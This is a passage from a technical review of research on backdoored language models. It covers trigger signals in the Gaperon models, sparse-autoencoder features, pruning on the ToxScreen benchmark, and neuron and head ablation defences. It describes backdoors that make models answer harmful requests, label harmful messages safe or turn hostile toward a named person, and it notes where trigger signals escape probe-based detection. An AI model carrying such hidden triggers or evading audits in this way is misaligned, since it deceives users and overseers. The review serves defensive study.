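After the early layers combine the tokens, the signal passes through more than twenty layers before the model favours French words. Kulumba and colleagues looked for signs of French along the way with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. They trained one probe per layer on 30 pairs of English and French sentences with the same meaning.

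The probes classified ordinary French text as French with high confidence at every layer. For triggered prompts, the estimated probability of French was close to zero through most of the middle and late layers, particularly from layer 17 to layer 26, and rose to nearly 1 only at the last layer. The signal was still present in these layers, since corrupting the last position at any of them removed the preference for French. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that distinguishes French from English. A defence that looks for signs of the target language before the last layer would therefore miss it.

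Kulumba and colleagues tried to confirm this geometrically but could not. At each layer, they subtracted the English vector from the French one for every pair of sentences and checked whether the 30 differences pointed the same way. The differences were consistent only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, they varied so much in direction that there was no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The researchers therefore rely on the patching experiments as their main evidence for the route.

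The probes' training data offers a simpler explanation. In an ordinary French sentence, both the text so far and the next word are French, whereas in a triggered prompt the text so far is English with a little Latin, and only the next word will be French. A probe that labels the prompt "English" may just be correct about the text it was given. Testing the probes on English prompts that ask for a French translation would help distinguish the two explanations. If the probes also label those prompts as English, the trigger's signal would not be hidden in any special way. The training set is also only 60 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Many different classifiers can separate so few vectors perfectly, and they may disagree on an unusual input.

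Under either explanation, a defender who used such probes would see nothing suspicious until the last layer. The result is also compatible with the shared heads, because one head can write in many directions. Lasnier and colleagues identified which heads carry the signal, whereas the probes test how the residual stream represents it.

### Scores for whole layers

Kulumba and colleagues also restored the output of each layer's attention block and MLP separately. The table lists these results with those for single heads. The ± figures are standard deviations across prompts.

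| Component | Layers | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest single head | 3–6 | 2 to 3 |
| Ten strongest heads together | 3–6 | 20 to 25 |
| Each MLP | 5–30 | −5 to −20 |
| Attention block | 17 | 22 ± 15 |
| Last MLP | 31 | 62 ± 8 |

The negative scores indicate that no single MLP from layer 5 to layer 30 makes a clear positive contribution of its own. They do not mean that the middle MLPs work against French, because restoring one block's output in a corrupted run creates a mismatch with the activations around it, which can push the result in the wrong direction.

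The same mismatch complicates the positive scores. Kulumba and colleagues add the 62% and the 22% and attribute the remaining 16% to smaller contributions and interactions. But a full sum would also include 26 MLPs with negative scores, so the percentages are better read as a ranking than as shares of a whole. The last MLP ranks first by a wide margin.

Layer 17 is harder to interpret. Its high patching score contradicts Kulumba and colleagues' own statement that no component between layers 8 and 30 contributes positively, and its effect varies widely from prompt to prompt. Other evidence also points to this layer. Lasnier and colleagues found one of its heads among the strongest for both the French and the German trigger. When Kulumba and colleagues blocked attention to the trigger's tokens in only the last layers, nothing changed, but the signal gradually weakened as they extended the block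 back towards layer 17. Yet in preliminary tests, neither zeroing the layer's whole attention output nor removing its heads individually weakened the switch enough to establish what the layer does. A defender who used patching scores to decide what to prune would have ranked layer 17 near the top and gained little by removing it.

### The last MLP and its neurons

The last MLP's score held up when Kulumba and colleagues replaced noise with common English words. They conclude that this block turns the hidden signal into higher scores for French words, and that it processes the signal the same way as ordinary French. The second conclusion has less support because it rests largely on triggered and ordinary French text becoming similar at the last layer. They did not patch the block on ordinary French text to compare its role there.

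Kulumba and colleagues patched the last MLP only as a whole and report no results for individual neurons. Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on this model's MLP outputs, but only at layers 15 and 26, so they didn't break down the last MLP either. The 62% could therefore come from a few neurons that strongly promote French words or from thousands that each contribute a little. Pruning might be practical only in the first case.

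Scoring these neurons should be easier than scoring neurons elsewhere, because no later layers complicate the calculation. The block's output only goes through a rescaling before the final matrix turns it into word scores. Apart from that rescaling, a neuron's contribution to the trigger's effect is

(a − a₀) × (u·w)

where a and a₀ are its activations with and without the trigger, u is its output vector, and w is the average of the final matrix's rows for the French words minus the average for the English ones. Ranking the neurons by this product would show how concentrated the effect is.

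Ranking the neurons again by comparing ordinary French sentences with their English translations would show whether the trigger uses neurons that ordinary French does not. If the two rankings agreed, the highest-scoring neurons would be the ones the model needs for all its French, and pruning them would cause the same problem as pruning the shared heads. If the rankings differed, a defender would have a short list of neurons worth testing by ablation.

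### Stopping the signal at the last trigger token

Kulumba and colleagues also tested whether they could remove the preference for French. In a run with a working trigger, they replaced the last position's vector with its corrupted version, one layer at a time. When the corruption was noise, this removed more than 100% of the preference at every layer, so the output ended up further from French than in the fully corrupted run. When the corruption used common words, which they tried at layers 5, 15 and 31, it removed about 95%.

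From layer 28 on, corrupting the first eight trigger tokens, separately or together, had almost no effect, but also corrupting the ninth removed about 108% of the preference. Almost any next-word prediction would show the same pattern at this depth, because the model calculates the scores from the last position. The early and middle layers are more informative. There, later heads could have rebuilt the signal from the other eight tokens after the corruption, but they did not, so the trigger apparently has no backup route.

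Every triggered prompt must pass through a single point, but the vector there also holds what the model needs to continue the text. A repair that overwrites this vector with noise or common words can produce nonsense. Kulumba and colleagues saw this in sample outputs but did not measure how much French or general ability the model lost. A low preference for French may therefore reflect nonsense rather than a return to English.

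These results cover one trigger in one model. Kulumba and colleagues also tried the German trigger, but the patching curves were too noisy to interpret. They think the model's German is too weak, because less than 1% of its training text was German. This can't be the whole explanation, because the German trigger works 98.3% of the time, and Lasnier and colleagues obtained clear layer-by-layer results for it in the same model. Kulumba and colleagues' measure may suit German poorly. They also caution that backdoors planted by fine-tuning, or ones that lead to harmful answers, may take a different route through the model.

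A better repair would remove only the trigger's part of the vector. Kulumba and colleagues leave open whether that part can be separated from ordinary French. One possible approach is an edit like Kim and colleagues', which removes a single direction from many layers. If the signal has its own direction in the middle layers, such an edit could stop it before it reaches the last MLP, without changing the heads and neurons the model uses for ordinary French.

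## Gaperon: features that detect the trigger and features that control the output

Kulumba and colleagues showed that the French trigger's signal passes through a single position, but they did not separate it from the other information in the vector at that position. Antoun and colleagues, from the same group at Inria, tried to separate it with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They split the activations of the two smaller Gaperon models into features, scored each feature by how well it detects the trigger, and tested whether the best detectors also control the output language.

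### How an autoencoder turns activations into features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations,

h = σ(Wx + b)

where W is a matrix with one row per feature, b is a list of constants, and σ sets small values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds x from the directions of the active features. In the JumpReLU design, which Antoun and colleagues used for most of their SAEs, σ leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero.

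Training pushes the SAE to rebuild x accurately from as few active features as possible. Suppose that x is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could use the first two, with activations of 3 and 4, but it will tend to use the third alone, with an activation of 5. If x often points in that direction after the trigger, one feature represents a signal that was spread over two coordinates.

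The SAEs for the 8B model had 32,768 or 131,072 features, and most were trained to target an average of one or five active features per token. Antoun and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention head outputs. They used three versions of the training text. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the ordinary pretraining mixture, about 1% of an enriched version and none of the third. SAEs for the 24B model did not train reliably, so the results cover only the smaller models.

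### Choosing the candidate features

Antoun and colleagues scored the features by F1, using 5,000 triggered prompts, 10,000 translation examples and 100,000 pretraining documents. The last two sets are controls, which lower the F1 of features that respond to French, translation or common kinds of text rather than to the trigger. They counted activations at every token of the control texts, but only at the last token of the trigger in triggered prompts, because the signal has to pass through that position.

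This makes a high F1 hard to achieve. The pretraining documents contain about 100 million tokens, so a feature that fired on every triggered prompt and on one control token in 20,000 would have only 50% precision. The best detector in one residual-stream SAE had 99.8% precision, or about ten false alarms in the whole control set.

However, the controls for each trigger did not include the other trigger. That same detector, feature 11807, had an F1 of 0.999 for both the French and the German trigger. It may respond to planted triggers in general, or to invented Latin. The choice between French and German must depend on something else, such as another feature or how strongly this one fires. In the 8B model, the two triggers shared at least one strong detector in 13 of the 27 layers that Antoun and colleagues could compare. In the 1B model, they shared none in ten layers.

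The intervention tests covered up to ten features from each SAE, chosen by highest F1 among those scoring above 0.05. Because this selects the features that best detect the trigger, the tests could have missed a feature that controls the switch without detecting the trigger.

### Testing suppression and induction

To test suppression, Antoun and colleagues added the trigger to 100 English prompts and let the model write up to 64 tokens. An automatic language identifier then labelled the text. They did this with the original model, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations, and with the candidate features removed from the reconstruction. The ablation drop is the rate of French with the full reconstruction minus the rate with the features removed.

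Ablations need to be compared with the full reconstruction because an SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly. If the reconstruction loses the trigger's signal, the model will write English even with no features removed, and a comparison with the original model would wrongly attribute the change to removing the features. Antoun and colleagues therefore accept an ablation result only if the model still switches language at least half the time with the full reconstruction in place.

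To test induction, they used English prompts without the trigger and added a multiple of one feature's direction to the activation:

x′ = x + αmd

Here d is the feature's direction, m is an estimate of the feature's highest activation on prompts without the trigger, and α is a strength between 0.5 and 4. The steering rate is the share of prompts on which the model writes in the target language when steered with the most effective combination of feature and strength.

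A feature is a detector if it has a high F1, and a causal handle if it passes either intervention test. It counts as part of the trigger's mechanism only if it is both.

### Layer 15 of the 8B model

The clearest comparison comes from layer 15, with SAEs trained on the enriched text. The table gives the best result for each site.

| Trigger | Site | F1 | Steering rate | Ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
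| French | Attention | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

Only the residual-stream features had a large effect on the output, but a defender who chose features by F1 would have had no reason to prefer one site over another.

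Each row combines the best results from four SAEs, so its three numbers may come from different SAEs. The next table shows the French-trigger results for each of the four residual-stream SAEs.

| Features in the SAE | Target for active features | Best F1 | Steering rate | French with full reconstruction | French after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
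| 32,768 | 5 | 1.000 | 0.01 | 0.00 | not valid |
| 131,072 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| 131,072 | 5 | 1.000 | 0.01 | 0.00 | not valid |

The first SAE gave the strongest single result in the study. Removing its candidate features cut the rate of French outputs from 82% to 3%, with 89% of outputs then in English. One feature alone accounted for 67 of those 79 points. The other three SAEs had features that detected the trigger just as well, but none of them could steer the model into French. Ablating the third SAE's features also did more damage, leaving only 47% of outputs in English and about a quarter in neither language.

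The two SAEs with a perfect F1 are the ones that failed the validity check. They should have rebuilt the activations more accurately, because they could use more features per token, yet with them the model stopped switching to French altogether. Antoun and colleagues do not explain this. A gentler test would subtract only the feature's contribution from the original activation, which would avoid the reconstruction error. It would also be closer to a practical repair, since even the successful SAE left mistakes in the French, such as "L'éducation est l clé".

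The attention and MLP features failed to control the output because the switch to French evidently does not depend on the details of what these two blocks add. When the SAE's rough reconstruction replaced the whole output of either block, the model still switched at least 97% of the time. This fits Kulumba and colleagues' finding that no MLP in the middle layers makes a clear positive contribution. The blocks respond to the trigger's signal in the residual stream, much as neuron A did in the three-neuron example, but add nothing necessary for the switch. The residual stream contains the accumulated signal from all the earlier layers, so removing a direction there can interrupt that signal.

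Some attention and MLP features may still control the output, because Antoun and colleagues trained these SAEs only at layers 15 and 26 of the 8B model, while patching had identified the attention block in layer 17 and the MLP in layer 31.

### Features that suppress the switch but cannot induce it

Removing the German features stopped the German switch completely, but activating them never produced German. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited training in German, and think one direction is not enough to make it start writing the language. Lasnier and colleagues report a similar asymmetry in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. When they ablated the attention heads that the trigger shares with ordinary language, the models became worse at predicting German text, but the two larger models did not become worse at predicting French text.

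One of Antoun and colleagues' results counts against their explanation. In an SAE trained without any trigger text, steering with a single residual-stream feature at layer 15 switched the output to German for 93% of English prompts. One direction is therefore enough to change the language, but it is unclear why the trigger's features do not provide that direction.

The steering formula may partly explain the low steering rates of the best detectors. It scales each push by m, the feature's highest activation on text without the trigger. A perfect detector never fires on such text, so its m would be zero and steering would add nothing, unless the program substitutes another value. The results fit this explanation. The SAEs trained without triggers, whose features were less selective, steered well in both languages. In the one enriched residual-stream SAE at layer 15 that steered into French,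 a second candidate feature had a precision of only 49%, so it did fire on text without the trigger. The low steering rates are therefore weak evidence that the best detectors cannot induce the switch. Scaling the push by the feature's activation on triggered prompts would show whether they can. The ablation results don't depend on m.

In other results, how well features detected the trigger did not match how much they controlled the output, and the scaling cannot explain the mismatch. In layer 12 of the 1B model, no feature had an F1 above 0.25 for the German trigger, but removing a set of these features lowered the rate of German by 86 points. In layer 26 of the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues compared JumpReLU SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, which nest several smaller dictionaries inside a large one. The best Matryoshka detector for German had an F1 of 0.96, but removing Matryoshka features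 never lowered the rate of German by more than 2 points. The best JumpReLU detector had an F1 of 0.74, and removing JumpReLU features lowered the rate by up to 73 points.

The reverse of the German result also occurs. In layer 8 of the 1B model, steering with one feature switched the output to French on 98% of English prompts, but no ablation lowered the rate of triggered French by more than 5 points. Such a feature can cause the switch to French, but the trigger apparently does not depend on it.

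Mahmoud and colleagues had found both patterns a few months earlier, in backdoors more harmful than a change of language. The table gives some results, in percent, for their shared features in Qwen3-8B.

| Feature | Backdoor | Reduction in ASR when suppressed | Rate of the behaviour when amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3459 | wrong sentiment labels | 0 | 89 |
| 25828 | unsafe advice when a country is mentioned | 81 | 0 |
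| 25828 | jailbreak | 89 | 2 |
| 33881 | wrong sentiment labels | 96 | 76 |

These features came from comparing a backdoored model with its clean original, not from F1, so the separation between suppression and induction does not depend on one selection method or on language switching. Suppression is more useful for repair, because a feature that can only induce the behaviour does not help a defender stop it. An auditor who does not have the trigger gets more use from induction, which can reveal a behaviour that ordinary prompts do not produce.

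### Late features with high attribution

In layer 31, the last layer of the 8B model, only three features passed the F1 threshold for the French trigger. Steering with any of them produced French on at most 3% of prompts. Removing all three raised the rate of triggered French from 71% to 77%.

All three features nevertheless looked important by attribution. Antoun and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation by the gradient of the logit difference between French and English words, then ranked the features by this product on each of 50 triggered prompts. They call a feature a driver if it is in the top 20 on at least half of the prompts. The three features were in the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of the prompts. Antoun and colleagues conclude that the output language is already fixed as French at this layer, and that the features merely reflect this.

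This is plausible, but the criterion for a driver is too loose. These SAEs were trained with a target of one active feature per token on average. If only a handful of features are active at the trigger's last token, nearly all of them will be in the top 20, however small their attribution. The strongest of the three features fires on 95% of triggered prompts, so its ranking in the top 20 on 92% of prompts adds little. Across all the layers of the 8B model, 63 of the 80 candidate features qualified as drivers. Ranking features by the size of their attribution might have separated the useful ones from the useless ones better than this cut-off.

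High attribution is also compatible with a failed ablation here. No later layers complicate the calculation, so a gradient should estimate a small change in the scores quite well. The three features may raise the scores of French words, as the words they promote suggest. But if French words score far enough above the alternatives, the model will still output French without those features.

### Audits without the trigger text

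The SAEs trained on text without triggers are meant to approximate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. At layer 15 of the 8B model, they still had features that detected the trigger well, with a best F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Residual-stream features from these SAEs steered 91% of prompts into French and 93% into German. However, the SAEs that steered best did not preserve the trigger's signal. When their full reconstructions replaced the model's activations, triggered prompts produced French only 16% of the time and never produced German, so the ablation test was not valid.

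At layer 26, the pattern was reversed. The best F1 for French was only 0.17, but removing residual-stream features lowered the rate of French from 75% to 39% and the rate of German from 92% to 39%. These repairs were partial, and they used features that someone ranking by F1 would be unlikely to select.

An auditor who did not know the trigger would find this much harder. The SAEs were trained without the trigger, but Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to decide which features to test. Without those prompts, an auditor could look for features that steer the model into French, but a model with no backdoor may also have such features if it can write French. Antoun and colleagues accept that tracing how the trigger produces the behaviour requires examples of the trigger.

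Mahmoud and colleagues tried to get around this by planting their own jailbreak backdoor and training a small classifier to recognise triggered prompts from the ten features that changed most. They then applied the classifier unchanged to other backdoors. Its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random triggered prompt a higher score than a random clean one, ranged from 0.60 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.81 in Gemma-3-12B. Guessing would give 0.5, so the classifier is better than chance, but it is too inaccurate to identify rare triggered prompts among ordinary traffic. It also has nothing to detect until someone uses the trigger, and building it requires a clean copy of the model.

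The same shared features worked better for prevention. Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed the features' directions while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on poisoned data. The ASR fell from 89% to 2% for the unsafe-advice backdoor and from 100% to 8.6% for the sentiment backdoor, although neither backdoor was used to choose the features. In Gemma-3-4B, however, the ASR of the unsafe-advice backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%. This defence can help developers who fine-tune on data they don't trust, but not an auditor who receives a finished model.

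### From feature scores to neuron scores

F1 measures how clearly a unit responds to the trigger, which is also what a neuron's activation difference is meant to capture. Antoun and colleagues measured it against 100 million tokens of control text, far more than DeCNIP or any of the head-pruning methods used, and found many units with almost no errors. Most of them were still useless for editing. Reducing the noise in earlier scores or adding controls would therefore not have identified the right features, because those scores measure a unit's response to the trigger and not its effect on the output.

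Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found the same separation in ordinary models. They gave each feature two scores. The input score measures how closely the words a feature promotes match the words that activate it, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the words it promotes. In Gemma-2, few features scored highly on both. One feature in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an output score close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though it had just read "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. On a steering benchmark, discarding features with low output scores raised the result from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. *Enhancing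 SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that selecting the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best choice for several steering methods and tasks.

A defender could use the output score as a second filter after F1, since calculating it takes one forward pass per feature and no trigger. However, this filter might well discard the feature that best controls French output in Gaperon, which is in layer 15 of 32. Arad and colleagues found that features in the middle layers tend to score poorly on both measures, probably because they act through later layers.

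A score can also combine the change in activation with the effect on the output. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) multiplied each feature's activation by how far its direction favours the attacker's label over the correct one. They compared the result for a poisoned model on triggered text with that for a clean model on clean text. One of the features with the largest changes in Gemma-2-9B had a mean activation of 15.6 in the clean model and 0.0 when the trigger was present. F1 could not have found this feature, because it is inactive on triggered prompts, and DeCNIP's rules would also miss the decrease. Setting suspicious features back to reference values while the model ran reduced the ASR to 10.8% or less in most of the tests where the attacker had mislabelled the poisoned examples. The method needs a clean copy of the model. It also measures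 only each feature's direct effect on the labels, so, like the output score, it has some difficulty with features that act through later layers.

None of these results identifies a neuron to prune, because many neurons and attention heads in different layers can write along the same direction in the residual stream. Ablating a feature also requires running the SAE inside the model, whereas pruning changes the weights once. An engineer could make the edit permanent by stopping every earlier block from writing along the feature's direction, as Kim and colleagues did with their trigger direction. For Gaperon, the first thing to check would be how well the model still translates into French, which Antoun and colleagues did not measure after ablation.

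## ToxScreen: whether backdoors are concentrated enough to prune

The Gaperon experiments cover only language switching in one family of models. Lasnier and colleagues caution in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that backdoors for harmful content or a change of tone may work differently. ToxScreen, a benchmark that Hughes and colleagues released in July 2026, allows a wider comparison. Its roughly 800 backdoored models range from 1 to 70 billion parameters and cover four kinds of target behaviour. Hughes and colleagues pruned these models to test the concentration hypothesis.

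### How the benchmark plants its backdoors

The four behaviours are:

- Refusal suppression: the model answers harmful requests.
- Misclassification: the model, acting as a safety filter, labels harmful messages "safe".
- Sentiment steering: the model answers in an extremely negative tone.
- Entity steering: the model is negative about one person, Elon Musk, whenever the prompt concerns him. Nobody inserts a trigger, because the subject itself is the trigger.

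The training data for each backdoor combines triggered prompts paired with the attacker's output, comparable trigger-free prompts paired with normal output, and ordinary instructions. Poisoned examples make up 10% of the data in most models and 1% or 5% in the rest. Some models received full fine-tuning and others low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

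The table gives the ASR in percent for the strongest backdoor of each kind, with the rate for untriggered prompts in brackets.

| Model | Refusal suppression | Misclassification | Sentiment steering | Entity steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38 (11) | 100 (13) | 83 (2) | 95 (0) |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 (13) | 100 (1) | 85 (1) | 63 (0) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 64 (1) | 100 (14) | 5 (2) | 92 (3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82 (23) | 15 (1) | 71 (1) | 97 (0) |
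| Gemma-3-12B | 79 (45) | 70 (0) | 75 (3) | 55 (0) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40 (0) | 96 (8) | 8 (1) | 100 (0) |

Even the strongest backdoors sometimes barely work, and the failures follow no simple pattern by size or behaviour. The weak ones affect the pruning test because it averages over all the models.

The backdoored models' average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of their clean twins'. The difference reached 10% on one of the tests, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Refusal suppression lowered the TruthfulQA score, while sentiment and entity steering raised it. A backdoor confined to its own circuit should not affect answers to such questions, so this is weak evidence against backdoors being completely separate from the rest of the model.

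### Pruning without using the trigger

Hughes and colleagues compared five pruning methods. Two are structured methods, which remove whole attention heads or whole MLP layers. The other three remove individual weights: the smallest in the whole model, the smallest in each layer, or a random selection. With each method, they pruned 10%, 50% and 90% of the model and measured the ASR and the MMLU score, which was about 0.58 before pruning.

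| Backdoor | What they pruned | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | 50% of heads | 21 | 10 | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal suppression | 50% of MLP layers | 21 | 7 | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal suppression | 50% of weights, whole model | 21 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Sentiment steering | 50%, structured | 46 | 26 | 0.44 |
| Sentiment steering | 90% | 46 | 61–81 | 0.24 |

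ToxScreen concludes that refusal suppression occupies a sparser circuit than general knowledge, because structured pruning cut its attack success rate by at least half while the models kept about 75% of their MMLU score. It considers the sentiment backdoor at least as spread out as general knowledge.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because MMLU questions have four options and a model that guesses scores 0.25. A fall from 0.58 to 0.44 is a loss of 24% of the score but 42% of the part above chance. Structured pruning cut the sentiment ASR by nearly the same proportion, 43%. It cut the refusal ASR by 52% when it removed heads and 67% when it removed MLP layers. Both cuts are larger than the above-chance MMLU loss, but not by a wide margin.

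The refusal models in the pruning test also had a low ASR before pruning, averaging 21% with the trigger. The strongest refusal backdoors in the first table average 54% with the trigger and 16% without it. If the untriggered rate in the pruning test was also near 16%, the trigger was adding about five points, and most of the fall to 10% after pruning came from the models becoming worse at answering harmful requests in general. Hughes and colleagues don't subtract the untriggered rate from the ASR they report for the pruned models.

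The rise in sentiment ASR at 90% sparsity may come from the judge scoring broken text as negative. An MMLU score of 0.24 is no better than guessing, and a model that damaged probably writes garbled or repetitive text. The judge, a Llama-3-8B model, can answer only yes or no to whether a response is strongly negative "rather than calm, neutral, or professional". Broken text is none of those three, so the judge may well answer yes. This is an inference, because Hughes and colleagues publish the judge's prompt but no sample outputs from the pruned models. The damage might instead have produced readable text that really is negative. Scoring the same models on untriggered prompts would help, because a judge that reacts to broken text should give high rates there too.

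The usual judge for refusal suppression errs in the other direction. It counts a response as a success only if it carries out the harmful request, so it scores broken text as a failure. Damage to the model can therefore lower the ASR for refusal suppression and raise the other ASR, even if pruning affects both backdoors equally.

None of the five strategies uses a unit's response to the trigger, so the experiment tests concentration, not sensitivity scores. It tests concentration only indirectly, because the result also depends heavily on whether the units can replace one another. If an engineer removes half the heads at random, a backdoor that depends on one head survives half the time. A backdoor that needs five heads together survives about 3% of the time, but if any one of the five is enough, it survives about 97% of the time. The most concentrated backdoor of the three therefore isn't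 the most fragile.

### Selecting neurons with the trigger

Guided selection gives very different results. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with LoRA, then used 100 examples per backdoor to search for the neurons to remove. They gave every neuron a mask and trained two sets of masks together. The first set had to leave a model that behaves normally with and without the trigger, and the second had to isolate a circuit that still produces the backdoor behaviour. A penalty kept the model large, the circuit small and the overlap between them low.

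The masks must end up exactly 0 or 1, but rounding has no useful gradient. The program therefore rounds the masks when it runs the model and ignores the rounding when it calculates gradients, a technique called the straight-through estimator. "Neuron" here means any output coordinate of a weight matrix, including the matrices inside attention blocks.

The table gives results on prompts from datasets that Yu, Fu and colleagues did not use to plant the backdoors. The triggers are a three-word phrase for the fixed refusal, the letters "cf" for the jailbreak and a poetic style for the wrong labels.

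| Model | Backdoor | Neurons removed (%) | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | Fixed refusal | 0.42 | 100 | 0.4 | 68.8 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.1 | Jailbreak | 0.13 | 96.1 | 5.5 | 69.4 | 67.9 |
| Llama-3.1 | Wrong labels | 0.14 | 100 | 30.1 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3 | Fixed refusal | 0.18 | 99.6 | 5.5 | 75.5 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3 | Jailbreak | 0.13 | 89.5 | 6.3 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
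| Qwen3 | Wrong labels | 0.08 | 100 | 6.6 | 77.2 | 76.3 |

Removing fewer than one neuron in 200 weakened the backdoor far more than removing half the heads did in ToxScreen, and the model lost much less knowledge. It also worked on a stylistic trigger, although less reliably in Llama. The models and attacks differ from ToxScreen's, but the gap is large enough to suggest that pruning without the trigger misses units that a defender who has it could find. The search directly optimises the effect of removing neurons, so it looks for neurons whose removal disables the backdoor rather than ranking them by their response.

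The figures from Yu, Fu and colleagues suggest that the backdoor circuit overlaps with the model's normal abilities, although they also claim that the two are separate. The isolated circuit that reproduces the fixed refusal contains about 1.7% of the neurons in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen3. Its overlap with the repaired model is almost exactly as large, so the repaired model keeps nearly all of the circuit's neurons. The 0.42% of neurons that they removed from Llama may be a bottleneck in a mechanism that otherwise uses ordinary components.

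A pruned model can have a low ASR and still be badly damaged. In ToxScreen's test without the straight-through estimator, the search removed only 0.10% of Llama's neurons, and the ASR was zero. But accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 72.5% to zero, and the MMLU score fell to 25.9, close to guessing.

### Large effects from single heads

An earlier experiment found that removing one attention head can weaken a backdoor considerably. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied a Qwen2.5-7B model whose backdoor makes it begin its answers with "Aha" after the phrase "Current year 2024". They defend the model by planting two more backdoors with known triggers, so that the new behaviour overrides the attacker's, and then training it to answer all the triggers normally. To see where the backdoors act, they ablated individual heads in the layers that mattered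 most.

The ablation makes a head pay equal attention to every token so far, instead of setting the head to zero, so the head still passes on information but no longer selects which. The table gives the resulting fall in ASR, in percent.

| Trigger | Average | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's first trigger | 53.6 | 38.2 | 60.2 |
| Defender's second trigger | 47.8 | 38.8 | 51.4 |
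| Attacker's trigger, before the defence | 40.2 | 39.8 | 43.2 |
| Attacker's trigger, after the new backdoors | 93.6 | 72.4 | 99.2 |

Lin and colleagues summarise the effect as a fall of 38% to 60%, but both ends of that range come from triggers they planted themselves. For the attacker's backdoor in its original state, the fall was close to 40% whichever head they ablated.

Such uniform effects are hard to explain if a few specialised heads carry the backdoor. Jin and colleagues found that heads become more alike when a trigger is present, which might explain why their effects are similar, but heads that do the same job should also be able to compensate for the loss of any one of them. Alternatively, the ablation may disturb the whole layer. Heads in Qwen2.5 share key matrices in groups, and the ablation shrinks both the queries and the keys, so it may disable several heads at once. An average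 over all the tokens may also be an unusual input for later layers. Lin and colleagues don't report the ablated models' clean accuracy, which would help distinguish these explanations.

In the second, more extreme example, an attacker had planted a jailbreak in the model by corrupting the human feedback used to train it. Ablating a single head in layer 5 or layer 11 reduced the ASR by 97%, averaged over all the heads in the layer. In layers 4, 6 and 7, the average reduction was 19% to 28%. The ablated model must have been producing refusals, because the test counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase, even broken text, as a successful attack. Without results for harmless requests, it is unclear whether the model had started refusing those as well.

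These effects don't fit ToxScreen's results. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads per layer. If removing each head in an important layer cut the ASR by 40% and the effects multiplied, removing half of that layer's heads would leave less than 0.1% of the original ASR. In ToxScreen, removing half of all the heads left almost half of the refusal ASR. The effects also differ greatly from the results for Gaperon, where no early head recovered more than about 3% of the trigger's effect.

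### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful comparison in *Backdoor Attribution*. They also used Qwen2.5-7B and almost the same trigger, "Current year: 2024". To score each attention head, they copied its average activation on triggered prompts into runs without the trigger and measured how much more likely the attacker's output became. They then set the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered prompts. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

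| Model | Behaviour | No heads removed | 1 head | 8 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong news label | 100 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Jailbreak | 75.8 | 60.9 | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong news label | 91.9 | 90.3 | 85.5 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 90.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreak | 78.9 | 75.0 | 77.3 | 54.3 |

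According to the abstract, ablating about 3% of heads reduces the attack success rate (ASR) by over 90%, and *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the work's ICML 2026 listing, repeats the claim. The claim holds in two of the six cases. In Qwen2.5, removing the best single head never lowered the ASR by more than four points, and removing 32 heads barely weakened the "Current year" backdoor, which makes the model refuse.

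The model and the trigger therefore can't explain why Lin and colleagues saw much larger effects. The type of ablation is a strong candidate. Zeroing deletes a head's contribution, whereas uniform attention replaces it with a different one that may interfere with later layers. If uniform attention disrupts the model generally, that would also explain why ablating different heads had nearly equal effects. Applying both ablations to the same heads of the same model, and measuring clean accuracy each time, would settle much of the question.

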